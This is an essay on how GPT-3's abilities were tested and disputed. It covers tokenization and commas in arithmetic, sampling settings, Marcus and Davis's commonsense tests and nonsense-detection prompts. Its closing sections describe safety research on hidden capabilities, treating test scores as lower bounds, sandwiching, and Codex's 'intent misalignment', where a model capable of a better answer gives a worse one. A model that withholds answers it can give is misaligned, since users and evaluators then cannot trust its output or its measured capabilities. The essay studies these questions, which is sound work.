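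Luck is not a plausible explanation. Someone guessing on 638 questions would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of attempts. The result is well above the 60% that Brockman got from the same model in 2023, and about level with the small fine-tuned model that had beaten GPT-3 in OpenAI's paper. The solved examples seem to have mattered as well as the extra step, since the original model got only 47% in 2023 when Brockman asked for the reasoning but gave no examples.

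### Numbers in pieces

GPT-3 receives text as tokens, without the separate letters or digits inside them. Gwern thinks this explains why it did badly at rhymes, puns and anagrams but well at closely related things such as satire. Tokens also represent numbers inconsistently. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *bpe blues +*, worked out how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits every number up to 9,999. It keeps 2500 whole, splits 3500 into 35 and 00, and splits 4500 into 4 and 500. About 96% of four-digit numbers become two tokens, 2% stay whole and the rest become three. To add two such numbers, GPT-3 has to learn what each piece is worth in each position, and the splits follow no clear pattern.

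Commas help GPT-3 with arithmetic because they break a number into groups of at most three digits, starting from the right. According to Gwern, Matt Brockman tested thousands of sums and found that commas raised accuracy several-fold and dollar signs raised it a little further. Gwern joked that GPT-3's arithmetic had improved about threefold within a week of launch.

He also tried 34,957 plus 70,764, the sum that the machine gets wrong in Alan Turing's imaginary dialogue. GPT-3 reliably got it wrong when the numbers were written without commas. With commas, a temperature of 0.15 and best-of ranking over 20 completions, it gave the right answer, 105,721. It also added dollar signs unprompted, which led Gwern to suggest that it had learned arithmetic mainly from financial documents.

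Floridi and Chiriatti (2020) had given another arithmetic failure as an example of GPT-3's limits. GPT-3 answered 50000 when asked to solve x + 40000 = 100000. Gwern wrote the numbers with commas, again used a low temperature and 20 completions, and got 60,000. His successes show that GPT-3 could solve these problems, but not how much the commas helped, because he changed several things at once.

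A later experiment separated the causes much better, though on newer models. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 additions with numbers of seven to nine digits, always at temperature zero. These models have a tidier tokenizer than GPT-3, which cuts numbers into groups of three from the left. Commas make the groups start from the right instead:

| | Tokens without commas | Digit groups with commas |
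|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

Without commas, the 830 and the 352 are in tens of thousands, but the 118 in the answer is in hundreds of thousands. Adding commas lines up the groups as in school arithmetic. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

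Singh and Strouse then checked whether the commas were responsible. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well when they marked the same groups. Separators that kept the left-to-right groups didn't help, and neither did extra spaces that gave the model more forward passes. The errors also followed a pattern. Without commas, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when the answer had more digits than either number, and nearly every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

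GPT-3.5 could also insert the separators itself when the solved examples in the prompt repeated each sum with separators before answering it. It then did nearly as well as when the tester supplied them. This strongly supports Gwern's view that token encoding can hide an ability, because the model did the reformatting as well as the addition. We can't infer from this result how large the effect was in GPT-3, whose tokenizer was more erratic.

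### Random sampling, and the trouble with removing it

Gwern sets the temperature as high as 1 for creative work such as fiction, but he sees no reason to risk sampling an unlikely token when a question has one right answer.

Setting the temperature to zero, the obvious remedy, can also cause failures. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum thread from mid-2020, Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 can give the wrong answer every time at temperature zero and the right answer almost every time with best-of ranking.

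Suppose that the likeliest first token, with a probability of 0.5, begins a wrong answer, and that the first token of the right answer has a probability of 0.4. After the wrong start, GPT-3 is unsure how to continue, and the likeliest ending has a probability of only 0.3. After the right start, the correct ending has a probability of 0.9. The complete answers then have these probabilities:

P(likeliest wrong answer) = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

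P(right answer) = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

At temperature zero, the software picks the likeliest first token and so gets the answer wrong every time. If it instead samples 20 complete answers at temperature 1 and keeps the likeliest, it will give the right answer whenever that answer is among the 20, which happens more than 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.64²⁰).

Gwern wrote that this had happened in some of the failures people were circulating, but he didn't identify them. Ranking doesn't help when the whole answer is a single token, because temperature zero already picks the likeliest answer. Gwern also found that ranking could make GPT-3's poetry worse, because repetitive and memorized lines tend to have high probabilities.

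Another person in the thread objected that GPT-3 with ranking is a different algorithm from GPT-3 without it, so different results shouldn't surprise anyone. This is correct, so "GPT-3 can't answer this" is incomplete unless the tester gives the settings. Some critics did, including Marcus and Davis, who ran nearly all their questions at both temperature zero and 0.7 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Neither setting they list includes ranking, so part of Gwern's objection would still apply.

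### What Gwern asks of critics

Gwern wants anyone who reports a failure to have tried a variety of prompts, checked that the settings suit the task, and read the failed completions to find where they go wrong. He complains about people who copy arbitrary settings, use the first prompt that comes to mind, and present the output as proof of what GPT-3 can't do.

Reading the failures can be informative. In the 2020 Word in Context run, GPT-3 wrongly judged that "end" had the same sense in "came to an inglorious end" and "The end was exciting". It had given "conclusion" as the synonym both times, so its comparison was reasonable. The problem was the synonyms, or perhaps the test, since many people would also say the two senses are the same.

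Users of the API could also see token probabilities. Gwern used them to check whether GPT-3 rated a prompt as unlikely, where a completion went wrong, and how close the right answer came to being chosen. If the right answer has a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.5, a better prompt may well be enough. The even split he found on parity gave no similar reason to expect that a better prompt would work. On Turing's sum, GPT-3 had low confidence in all its answers when the numbers were written without commas, and much higher confidence when commas were added.

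These demands are reasonable, but Gwern directs them at the critics, and the enthusiasts needed similar ones. The forum thread lists ways casual users were fooling themselves. They redrew until they got a good reply, trimmed text they didn't like and shared the interesting transcripts, and readers then passed on the most impressive ones. One participant had started noting every redraw and including some failures. Gwern replied that bad prompting was the bigger bias. He estimated that selection can make a 1% success rate look like 100%, while a bad prompt can reduce a 100% success rate to less than one in a billion. Those numbers are illustrative, and he also published no count of the tasks behind his "overwhelming majority".

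Careful testing also takes a lot of work, and there is no reliable method for it. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* says that designing prompts with written working is more like art than science. Gwern concedes that researchers can't tailor prompts for scores of benchmarks. He suggests fine-tuning the model on all the benchmarks together, which he expects to do at least as well as the right prompts with much less human effort.

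He doesn't say how many prompts a tester should try before giving up, and OpenAI had no general answer years later. Dent (2023), posting on the company's user forum, quoted OpenAI's advice that when GPT-3 fails, it depends whether you should search for a better prompt, fine-tune on thousands of examples, or assume that the model is incapable and move on.

### When Gwern accepts that the model can't

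Gwern accepts that GPT-3 has limits. Once he has ruled out the four causes, he is willing to consider that language models may never solve a particular problem. He also firmly claims that no clever prompt will make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, because its tokens hide how words sound.

Gwern's evidence about rhyme is stronger than a few failed prompts. By his account, many API users tried hard to get GPT-3 to rhyme, partly to prove him wrong, and failed. They sometimes got common rhymes it had memorized, but not new ones on words they chose. Gwern tried spacing out the letters, which had helped with anagrams, and adding phonetic spellings in several positions, but nothing produced a breakthrough with rhyme. He also had an explanation that predicted the failure in advance. His prediction that larger models would bring only minor improvements was less accurate. He later noted that GPT-4 solved many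 more of the rhyming and punning tasks, though it still failed some.

The rhyming case exposes a problem with his list of four causes that testers are supposed to rule out first, because he blames GPT-3's inability to rhyme on one of them, token encoding. Poor prompts and bad settings are the tester's mistakes, but token encoding and context length are fixed features of GPT-3 that a tester can only sometimes work around. Commas get around the encoding problem in arithmetic, so it is fair to blame a tester who leaves them out. Nobody found an equivalent for rhyme, so it is wrong to tell testers there that "the failure was their own."

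## The critics' case that unreliable success is not understanding

Gwern judged GPT-3 by the best answer a fair prompt could get from it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and the founder of two AI companies, and Ernest Davis thought this far too generous. People who ask GPT-3 a real question don't know which wording will work, and they need to know whether to trust the reply. Marcus and Davis (2020) argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that people shouldn't trust it, because GPT-3 makes mistakes that nobody who understood the situation would make.

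### The grape juice

The critics' best-known example is a short story. You pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice, then absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Grape juice is harmless, and Ocean Spray sells the two juices mixed. In GPT-3's continuations of two other stories, a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit, and someone who needs to get a wide table through a doorway cuts the door in half with a table saw, which can't cut a door that is still standing.

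Marcus and Davis argue that GPT-3 learns which words tend to follow which others and infers nothing about the world. In their view, GPT-3 wrote a phrase about death because such phrases often follow ones like "so you drink it". A person would have thought about whether the mixture was safe.

Marcus and Davis's full list of tests supports this explanation better than their article does. It includes the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. At temperature zero, GPT-3's continuations had the drinker end up in hospital all three times. Marcus and Davis graded these as successes, but together with the death in the grape-juice story, these results suggest that GPT-3 would have predicted harm whatever the drink was.

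A prompt programmer would blame the story in the prompt. Gwern advises against irrelevant details in prompts, because writers seldom mention details that don't matter. A character who mixes something into a drink by accident and can't smell it is usually about to be poisoned. In one run, GPT-3 added a moral about knowing what you are drinking. If it was writing a cautionary tale, death is a reasonable ending, although a competent author would have chosen a more plausible poison.

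Marcus and Davis expected this kind of objection. They recast the story as a multiple-choice question, adding an introduction that said some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". This didn't persuade them, because a user can't know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. They write that an optimist takes any hint of success to mean that "there must be a pony in here somewhere", a reference to the joke about a child digging happily through manure. They deny that one successful wording shows GPT-3 had the knowledge all along and was merely confused by the language. They argue that its grammar is perfect but that it lacks a sense of what the words mean.

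The reworded question is weak evidence for either side. It has two options, so a guess would be right half the time, and the article doesn't report asking the same question about bleach. If GPT-3 had sorted twenty liquids correctly in this format, the optimist would have a good case.

The critics' practical objection is much stronger. Someone who already knows that grape juice is harmless can reword the question until GPT-3 gives the right answer, but someone who doesn't know can't tell when to stop rewording. This is compatible with Gwern's claim, which is about what knowledge GPT-3 has, not whether a user can rely on its answers. Marcus and Davis go further and conclude that GPT-3 understands almost nothing, but unreliability alone doesn't establish that.

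### The 157 tests

Marcus and Davis had no access to GPT-3, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests in August 2020. He ran all of them at temperature zero, and all but nine also at the settings he preferred, which were a temperature of 0.7, a cut-off that discards the least likely tokens, and a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, meaning nearly right or barely possible.

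Summers-Stay ran some prompts at both temperature zero and a more random setting. On the first 21 of these, GPT-3 succeeded 14 times at temperature zero and twice at the more random setting, where its answers tended to start well and then drift off topic. On a prompt about getting flour from under a sack of potatoes, for example, it described moving the potatoes but then wrote that someone had stolen the butter. The comparison slightly favors temperature zero, because GPT-3 often repeated itself there and the graders overlooked this. The gap is still good evidence for Gwern's advice to keep the temperature low when testing for correct answers.

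Two of the six failures printed in the article were successes at the other setting, temperature zero. At that setting, GPT-3 sensibly proposed taking the dining table apart. In a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the printed version ends with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at temperature zero the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. The article links to the full list, so Marcus and Davis weren't hiding anything, but anyone who read only the article would have underestimated GPT-3.

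Some of the grades are debatable too. GPT-3 failed one item for having a diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, on the grounds that nobody does this in a restaurant. Surge AI, a company that organizes human evaluations of language models, later questioned whether some of Marcus's "failures" were mistakes and asked what an intelligent model should write.

Marcus and Davis themselves call the totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be hard for the technology of the time. They had also tried them in AI Dungeon first and dropped the ones it answered reasonably, without recording how many.

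### What the screening does

Gwern cites these tests as a warning that AI Dungeon is a poor substitute for GPT-3, because the game had failed all the questions and GPT-3 solved about half of them through the API. He is probably right about the game, given its fine-tuning and its use of GPT-2 for first replies. But the tests don't show this, because when a system samples its answers randomly, retrying questions it failed once will produce some correct answers even if the system hasn't changed.

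Suppose that AI Dungeon has some probability p of answering a given question well on any one try, and that p varies between questions. Among the questions that fail the first time, the share that would succeed on a second try is

P(success on second try | failure on first) = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

where E is the average over all the questions tried. If p is 0.45 for every question, then 45% of the failures would succeed on a second try in AI Dungeon itself, which is exactly the rate that Summers-Stay got from GPT-3. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third would succeed. If AI Dungeon always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, none would. A second run in the game would have shown how much of the recovery was luck.

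The screening also makes GPT-3 look worse than it was. Marcus and Davis discarded the questions that AI Dungeon answered well, and because AI Dungeon ran on a version of GPT-3, those questions were probably easy for GPT-3 too. GPT-3's success rate on all the questions they wrote was therefore probably above 45%, but nobody can say by how much.

### Testing again in 2022

Almost two years later, *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022) argued that larger models would fix such mistakes. Alexander gave six prompts that GPT-3 had failed to text-davinci-002, the newer model that OpenAI also sold as GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and its answer to the sixth was questionable. Alexander saw a cycle in which Marcus finds a trivial task that an AI fails, a bigger model then does the task, and the critics move on to something slightly harder. A 2020 forum post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, had made a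 similar argument after GPT-3 was given GPT-2's failures and handled them all well.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that someone who retests only failures can detect improvement but not decline. They reran nearly the whole set and found some of each. In 2020, GPT-3 had correctly worked out that if there are six frogs on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven. The 2022 model answered five. The overall results were:

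| Grade | 2020 model, 157 tests | 2022 model, 80 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Failure | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

They called this a slight improvement, while granting that the new model's errors were subtler and that it gave far fewer bizarre answers.

Davis and Marcus are right about Alexander's method. His six prompts included the dining table and the cigarette, and the 2020 model had already answered each of these correctly at one of its two settings, so two of his four successes may not be improvements. The frog example has the same weakness, though, because one wrong answer at a temperature of 0.7 could easily be bad luck. Davis and Marcus acknowledge that results would vary if someone ran the tests again.

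Davis and Marcus's comparison probably understates the progress, because they ran the new model only at temperature 0.7, whereas about half of the 2020 tests were at zero. On the same 21 prompts, the new model succeeded 8 times. The old model had succeeded 2 times at the more random setting and 14 times at zero. So the new model did much better than the old one at a roughly similar level of randomness. Twenty-one prompts aren't many, but they are enough to make "slight" look like a doubtful description of the progress.

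Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, agreed that the systems had improved. For him the real question was what it means that he and Davis can break them at all, and that examples that once failed later work. Alexander's next reply, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, pointed out that small children, dreamers and adults who aren't concentrating make the same sort of mistakes. Alexander once dreamt that his bride didn't turn up to their wedding and that he married a friend instead to avoid disappointing the guests, which made complete sense to him at the time.

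The comparison with sleeping people is a good answer to the claim that one absurd reply proves a system has no model of the world. It is a weaker answer to the objection about reliability, because people don't rely on someone who is asleep to tell them whether a drink is safe.

### "Yo be real"

One dispute between the two sides concerned nonsense questions. Kevin Lacker, who had got GPT-3 to say that a foot has two eyes, also asked it how to sporgle a morgle, and it answered that you use a sporgle. When he asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. It also said that it understood these questions. People who cited Lacker's post as proof of GPT-3's stupidity tended to leave out his caveat. He had used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which contains only sensible questions, and he warned that a different prompt could change the results drastically.

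Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon wrote a prompt that got GPT-3 to reject nonsense questions. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples of nonsense. Cammarata told Arram Sabeti that he hadn't tried many prompts. Sabeti wondered whether Cammarata had just been lucky, so he added more examples and ran a larger test at temperature zero, described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. It now rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has, but still answered that a chicken has two eyes and a spider has eight.

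GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that the prompt's only two questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, and adding two sensible ones fixed the error. He then rewrote some of the prompt's nonsense questions as sensible ones, and GPT-3 rejected six out of eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" The score of 29 out of 36 does not include these results. GPT-3 was evidently relying partly on whether a question resembled the examples of nonsense, although that can't explain how it told a foot from a chicken.

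The argument resumed in June 2022, when Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender used similar questions in The Economist to argue that GPT-3 had a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath its surface. The forum user rictic answered in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* with a version of the same prompt and flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense. On the first and only attempt, text-davinci-002 reliably distinguished the two.

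Davis (2022) suspected that the model was separating the ordinary from the unusual, so he tried his own version of the prompt. The model answered "Yo be real" to some sensible questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine and eight) and whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings near a hot dog stand. It could not say whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. Davis judged that it did better than chance on a small sample but was certainly not reliable, and his suspicion was at least partly right.

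A commenter on rictic's post got similar results, including the reply "Yo be real" to a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents. Gwern blamed the sampling and reran the questions with best-of ranking over 20 completions. GPT-3 now answered that there was no record of five obscure or imaginary things, including an undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa. Gwern concluded that the ability was there. The answers had improved, but GPT-3 also named two apparently made-up great-grandparents and replied "Yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, a question it had answered correctly in the commenter's run.

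Another commenter argued that announcing some questions will be nonsense makes the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, perhaps one in 10,000, but after the announcement a reader might expect one in three. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the question are the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense (odds of 4 to 1), the reader needs evidence of these strengths:

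Without the announcement: 4 ÷ (1/9,999) ≈ 40,000

With the announcement: 4 ÷ (1/2) = 8

A crude cue, such as words from two unrelated subjects in one sentence, might provide a factor of 8 but hardly one of 40,000. The numbers are guesses, but the argument explains the false alarms as well as the successes. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis told the model to watch for illogical questions and then asked for help growing delphiniums. It answered that the question was illogical because somebody having trouble growing delphiniums couldn't be an expert in them.

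So the prompt refuted the claim that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense at all. But Lacker had tested whether GPT-3 would notice nonsense without a warning, and the prompt didn't show that it would. Later models made that criticism outdated too. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, a commenter on rictic's post reported that it handled a similar set of questions without any special prompt.

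### Hand-picked and unrepeatable samples

Davis describes the results in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* as somewhat cherry-picked for failure. Few enthusiasts were as open about picking successes. In one example, the model was told to think step by step and asked when a dead cow would be alive again, and it answered nine months. It correctly answered never in another version, which asked whether the cow would ever be alive again.

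One participant in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that people were trying to make GPT-3 succeed when they would have learned more by making it fail in informative ways. A model that can add short numbers might have learned to add, or it might have stored a table of answers. The participant wanted people to study GPT-3's wrong answers to long sums, which clearly weren't random. This was good advice, and Brown and colleagues had already found that many of the errors came from failing to carry a one.

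Repeating an experiment was even harder. AI Dungeon didn't save a player's full history of edits and redraws, so a linked transcript contained only the version the player had kept. Gwern reports a dramatic drop in the game's quality in March 2021, and the tricks needed to get good answers changed too, so anyone who tried to repeat a July 2020 experiment a year later was testing a different system.

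The thread's best suggestion was to publish an exact method for testing a single task, such as judging whether brackets balance, with a rule for when to stop generating. Several people would then use it to measure GPT-3's accuracy independently. Another participant proposed rewording each prompt several ways, because a person would continue two tellings of Little Red Riding Hood in much the same way, but GPT-3 might not.

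A published method with a known success rate would also address much of Marcus and Davis's complaint, because users would know in advance which wording to choose and how far to trust it. By this standard, the Word in Context run, with 69.3% of 638 questions answered correctly, is more useful than any number of impressive transcripts.

### Would larger models be any smarter?

Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 had inherited GPT-2's basic flaws. The blogger nostalgebraist reached a similar conclusion after reading tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist agrees with Gwern that prompting vastly underestimates what a model knows, but also considers it a bad way to measure progress. A larger model is better both at guessing what the tester wants and at doing it, and a higher score doesn't show which of these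 improved.

On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. nostalgebraist drew two possible conclusions, and no amount of prompting could show which was right. Either GPT-3 was far more able than its scores suggested, or making the model 500 times larger had added very little.

nostalgebraist leaned towards the second view, expecting larger models to use existing abilities more consistently without becoming smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. One GPT-3 sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film, kills Dumbledore, has him alive in a hospital wing and then turns into a cheerful film review. Larger models would go longer before a collapse like this, nostalgebraist thought, but would collapse just as badly when it came.

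A prompt programmer called janus replied that making fewer mistakes can amount to a new ability, for the same reason as in Gwern's toy model of written steps. If any wrong token ruins a 100-token task, raising the accuracy on each token from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from almost zero to 37%. nostalgebraist hadn't considered this argument before and thought it might explain why arithmetic had improved so suddenly.

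janus also had a striking example of inconsistency. GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python. To janus, this meant that GPT-3 could sort but often failed to use the ability. nostalgebraist suspected that it had no general method for sorting and was blending many half-remembered programming tutorials. The three percentages fit both accounts.

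nostalgebraist wrote the essay in July 2021 and by November no longer endorsed all of it, having learned of early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of hard tests, in which some abilities jumped at around 100 billion parameters. The forecast has aged badly. It held that models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it, and models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those models also had training in written reasoning, so size alone doesn't deserve the credit, but they are plainly smart in ways that GPT-2 wasn't. The warning about test scores holds up much better, because it doesn't depend on how good the models eventually became.

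### Fixed examples and general abilities

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, reports that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. This retest also covered only failures, but luck is a poor explanation for the result. If those were all the problems tried and GPT-4 had an even chance of solving each, it would solve all 15 about once in 33,000 attempts. GPT-4 may have seen some of the problems in its training text, since Marcus and Davis had published them with explanations. Even so, a later GPT solved examples of the kind of weakness that Marcus and Davis had called fundamental flaws of GPT.

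Marcus had already offered in 2022 to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. The offer is preserved on *GPT-4*, an index page for Alexander's blog. Passing 15 old problems doesn't settle the bet, because it was about new ones.

Alexander did make a bet with someone else in June 2022, about image generators. He would win if, by June 2025, an image generator could produce a picture with every element in the right place for at least three of five complicated prompts. He claimed victory within months, but an independent evaluation did not support his claim. Alexander (2025) reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that a version of ChatGPT later met the terms.

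In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that five prompts could show AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. He has a point, but the same reasoning applies to *GPT-3, Bloviator*, whose six failures were also on chosen prompts and so can't rule out a general ability.

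## How safety researchers took up the idea

Safety researchers heard about the GPT-3 experiments early because they read the same websites as many of the people running them. These were mainly the discussion forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which is for research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want). By 2023, proposals for testing whether AI models are dangerous assumed that a model might have abilities its tests had missed. Links and quotations show that Gwern and the prompt programmers influenced the first forum discussions. Their influence on the later papers is harder to establish because some safety researchers already had similar ideas.

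### Interviews with Stephen Hawking

In the summer of 2020, the safety researcher Alex Turner published AI Dungeon conversations, most of them with a simulated Stephen Hawking, in *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* In one, Turner asked what would happen to a bullet fired straight up if there were no air resistance and gravity stopped forever after three seconds. The simulated Hawking correctly answered that it would never come back. Turner then asked how long gravity would have to last for the bullet to fall, and Hawking said about two minutes. In that time, gravity slows a bullet by 9.8 × 120 = 1,176 meters per second, and the fastest rifle bullets start at about 1,200, so Turner judged the answer roughly correct. But Hawking then said that a bullet would never return after three minutes of gravity, which contradicts the previous answer.

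Turner was fairly careful, marking most of the resampled answers and admitting that only about 30% of the answers to one question were decent. GPT-3 never worked out how many birthday cakes someone had received, despite many attempts. Turner's main advice was to get a "smart" instance of GPT-3, for example by first asking the Hawking character many other physics questions.

Another participant gave a simulated Hawking the questions that Marcus had used to show that GPT-2 lacked common sense. The prompt described Hawking as very smart and as answering even silly questions correctly. When he was asked how many cookies were on three plates with one cookie each, he said eight. GPT-3 then wrote the player's next line without being asked, in which the player disagreed and gave the right answer, three. The participant concluded that GPT-3 clearly knew more than its answers often showed.

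This is a nice illustration, since the same model got the question wrong as one character and right as another, but it isn't strong evidence, because the word "three" was already in the question. In a weaker example from the thread, one person got an impressive continuation of a logic puzzle about "blargs" and "schminkies" on the first try, then several rounds of nonsense, and decided that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but "thinks it's supposed to act like a dumb human." A lucky guess could also explain one good answer followed by nonsense.

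A reply to the Hawking experiment gave two reasons why GPT-3 might be more capable than its output suggested. The model has to imitate stupid writing as well as clever writing, so it may perform below its ability, and random sampling shows only part of what it could have written. The reply then quoted the sampling claim from Gwern's page, so the page's influence is clear. Gwern also joined the discussion and linked to an earlier run of Marcus's questions.

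The participants also noticed that it wasn't clear what "know" meant. Suppose GPT-3 explains gravity using Newton's theory 90% of the time and general relativity 10% of the time. One participant suggested that it is then most of the way to finding the better theory, because it needs only a little more evidence to become confident. Going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81, or about six yes-or-no answers. It is less clear whether GPT-3 understands gravity if it gives general relativity 10% of the time, Newton's theory 20% and irrelevant text 70%. The participant thought that the ordinary concept of knowing no longer worked in that case, and nobody in the thread had a better one.

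### Scores as lower bounds

For measurement, the lesson was that a test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose a(p) is a model's accuracy when a tester uses prompt p. If ability means the best accuracy that any fair prompt can get, then:

highest a(p) among the prompts tried ≤ highest a(p) among all fair prompts

Trying more prompts can raise the best score found for a model but never lower it. On Word in Context, for example, OpenAI got a chance-level score from GPT-3, which looked like a measurement of the model's ability until someone used a two-step prompt and got a far better score from the same model.

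The bound applies to a model's real accuracy with each prompt, which a measured score can exceed by luck. If a tester tries 100 useless prompts on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, each will score about 50% on average, but the best will probably score around 62%. A tester who reports only the best score will claim an ability that doesn't exist. Testing the winning prompt again on new questions guards against this, but few people did so in 2020.

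A lower bound on ability is enough for a company buying a translation system, which mostly wants to know that the system can translate at least as well as it did in testing. Someone who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon needs an upper bound, which an ordinary test score doesn't provide.

### Knowing without saying

The other lesson, about alignment, was that a model trained only to continue text might have the information a user wants and still not provide it.

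John Wentworth, another contributor to the forum, developed this point in a 2020 post about alignment as a bottleneck to GPT-3's usefulness. The post links the idea directly to the prompt programmers, since Wentworth mentions both Turner's advice about imitating smart people and the prompts that got GPT-3 to object to nonsense. Wentworth separates two questions:

- Would human writing that starts with this prompt probably contain what the user wants? This is mainly about the prompt, and Wentworth calls it alignment.
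- How closely does GPT-3's text match what people would really write? This is about GPT-3's ability.

Wentworth thought in 2020 that ability was still a bigger problem than alignment, but that companies knew how to improve ability by making models larger. Nobody had a comparable plan for alignment. If someone asked a far better model for the design of a cheap fusion generator, an accurate imitation of human writing would contain a crank's design, because people who claim to have such a design are usually cranks. This would happen even if the model could have worked out a real one. Wentworth suggested disguising the request as a chapter in a book that had already explained motors, antennas and water pumps, but admitted that the model might just write science fiction.

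Wentworth was more willing than Gwern to attribute failures to the model rather than the prompt, and gave long addition as something GPT-3 couldn't do with any prompt. That claim was too confident, since Gwern got better results on arithmetic by putting commas in the numbers.

One commenter objected that completing text was only a detail of how OpenAI sold GPT-3. The commenter said the company could just as easily let users supply examples of questions and good answers, which would probably work better than any prompt. The commenter also worried that people would start calling every gap between a real system and an ideal one an "alignment problem". Wentworth replied that a failure isn't an alignment failure if a better predictor would fix it. The commenter was right that clever prompts weren't the only option, and within two years OpenAI was selling models fine-tuned to follow instructions.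 But that also supports Wentworth's distinction, because training a model to do what users ask is a way of working on alignment.

### Getting advice from a model that knows more than you

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (March 2021), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds safety research, proposed turning the problem into a research program. Her main example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could perhaps give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But what it did was more like imitating a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people could get the best advice GPT-3 could give, and how they could tell they had got it.

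The second part of this is hard, because someone who knows less than the model can't easily check its answers. Cotra's proposed solution, which she called "sandwiching", uses two groups of people, one more capable than the model at some task and one less capable. For a model that writes code, it would work like this:

1. Expert programmers fine-tune the model with their own examples and feedback, which shows roughly how well it can do.
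2. People who can't program try to get equally good results from the model, without any help from the experts.
3. The researchers compare the two results.

The experts give researchers an independent standard for how much of a model's ability they have brought out, which the prompt programmers never had. The standard isn't perfect, since a model might know things that the experts don't, but it's much better than one person's feeling that GPT-3 was capable of more.

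Cotra didn't show that GPT-3 had good health advice to give, and the commenters disagreed about how much of its ability was hidden. One reader of Cotra's essay pointed out that the same argument would apply to mechanics, chemistry and politics, which would make GPT-3 a mild superintelligence with an unknown portion of its intelligence hidden. Alternatively, GPT-3 might have absorbed sound medicine, folk remedies and quackery simply as things people say, without anything inside it marking which were true. In that case there would be no best advice for a prompt to draw out, and people would have to supply the judgment themselves.

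This dispute matters because Cotra ultimately cared about questions that no expert has answered, and a prompt that asks for an expert's opinion will fail on those. Such a prompt will work if GPT-3 has learned what experts say, whether or not it has also learned that they are right.

It's not clear how much the prompt programmers influenced Cotra's argument. She cites the results of certain prompts as suggestive evidence about GPT-3's medical knowledge. But someone from OpenAI commented that the company was doing similar work, largely because of the influence of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had been writing about this kind of alignment since at least 2018. Gwern's claim and Christiano's work fit together well, so it's easy to credit one with the effects of the other.

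### Buggy code in, buggy code out

OpenAI ran a controlled test of the idea a few months later. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public code. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to continue bad code with more bad code, even when it could write good code, because imitating a bad programmer accurately means writing bad code.

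They needed a definition to test this. Chen and colleagues call a model "intent misaligned" if it gives answer B when the user would prefer answer A, and two other things are true:

- The model is capable of giving A.
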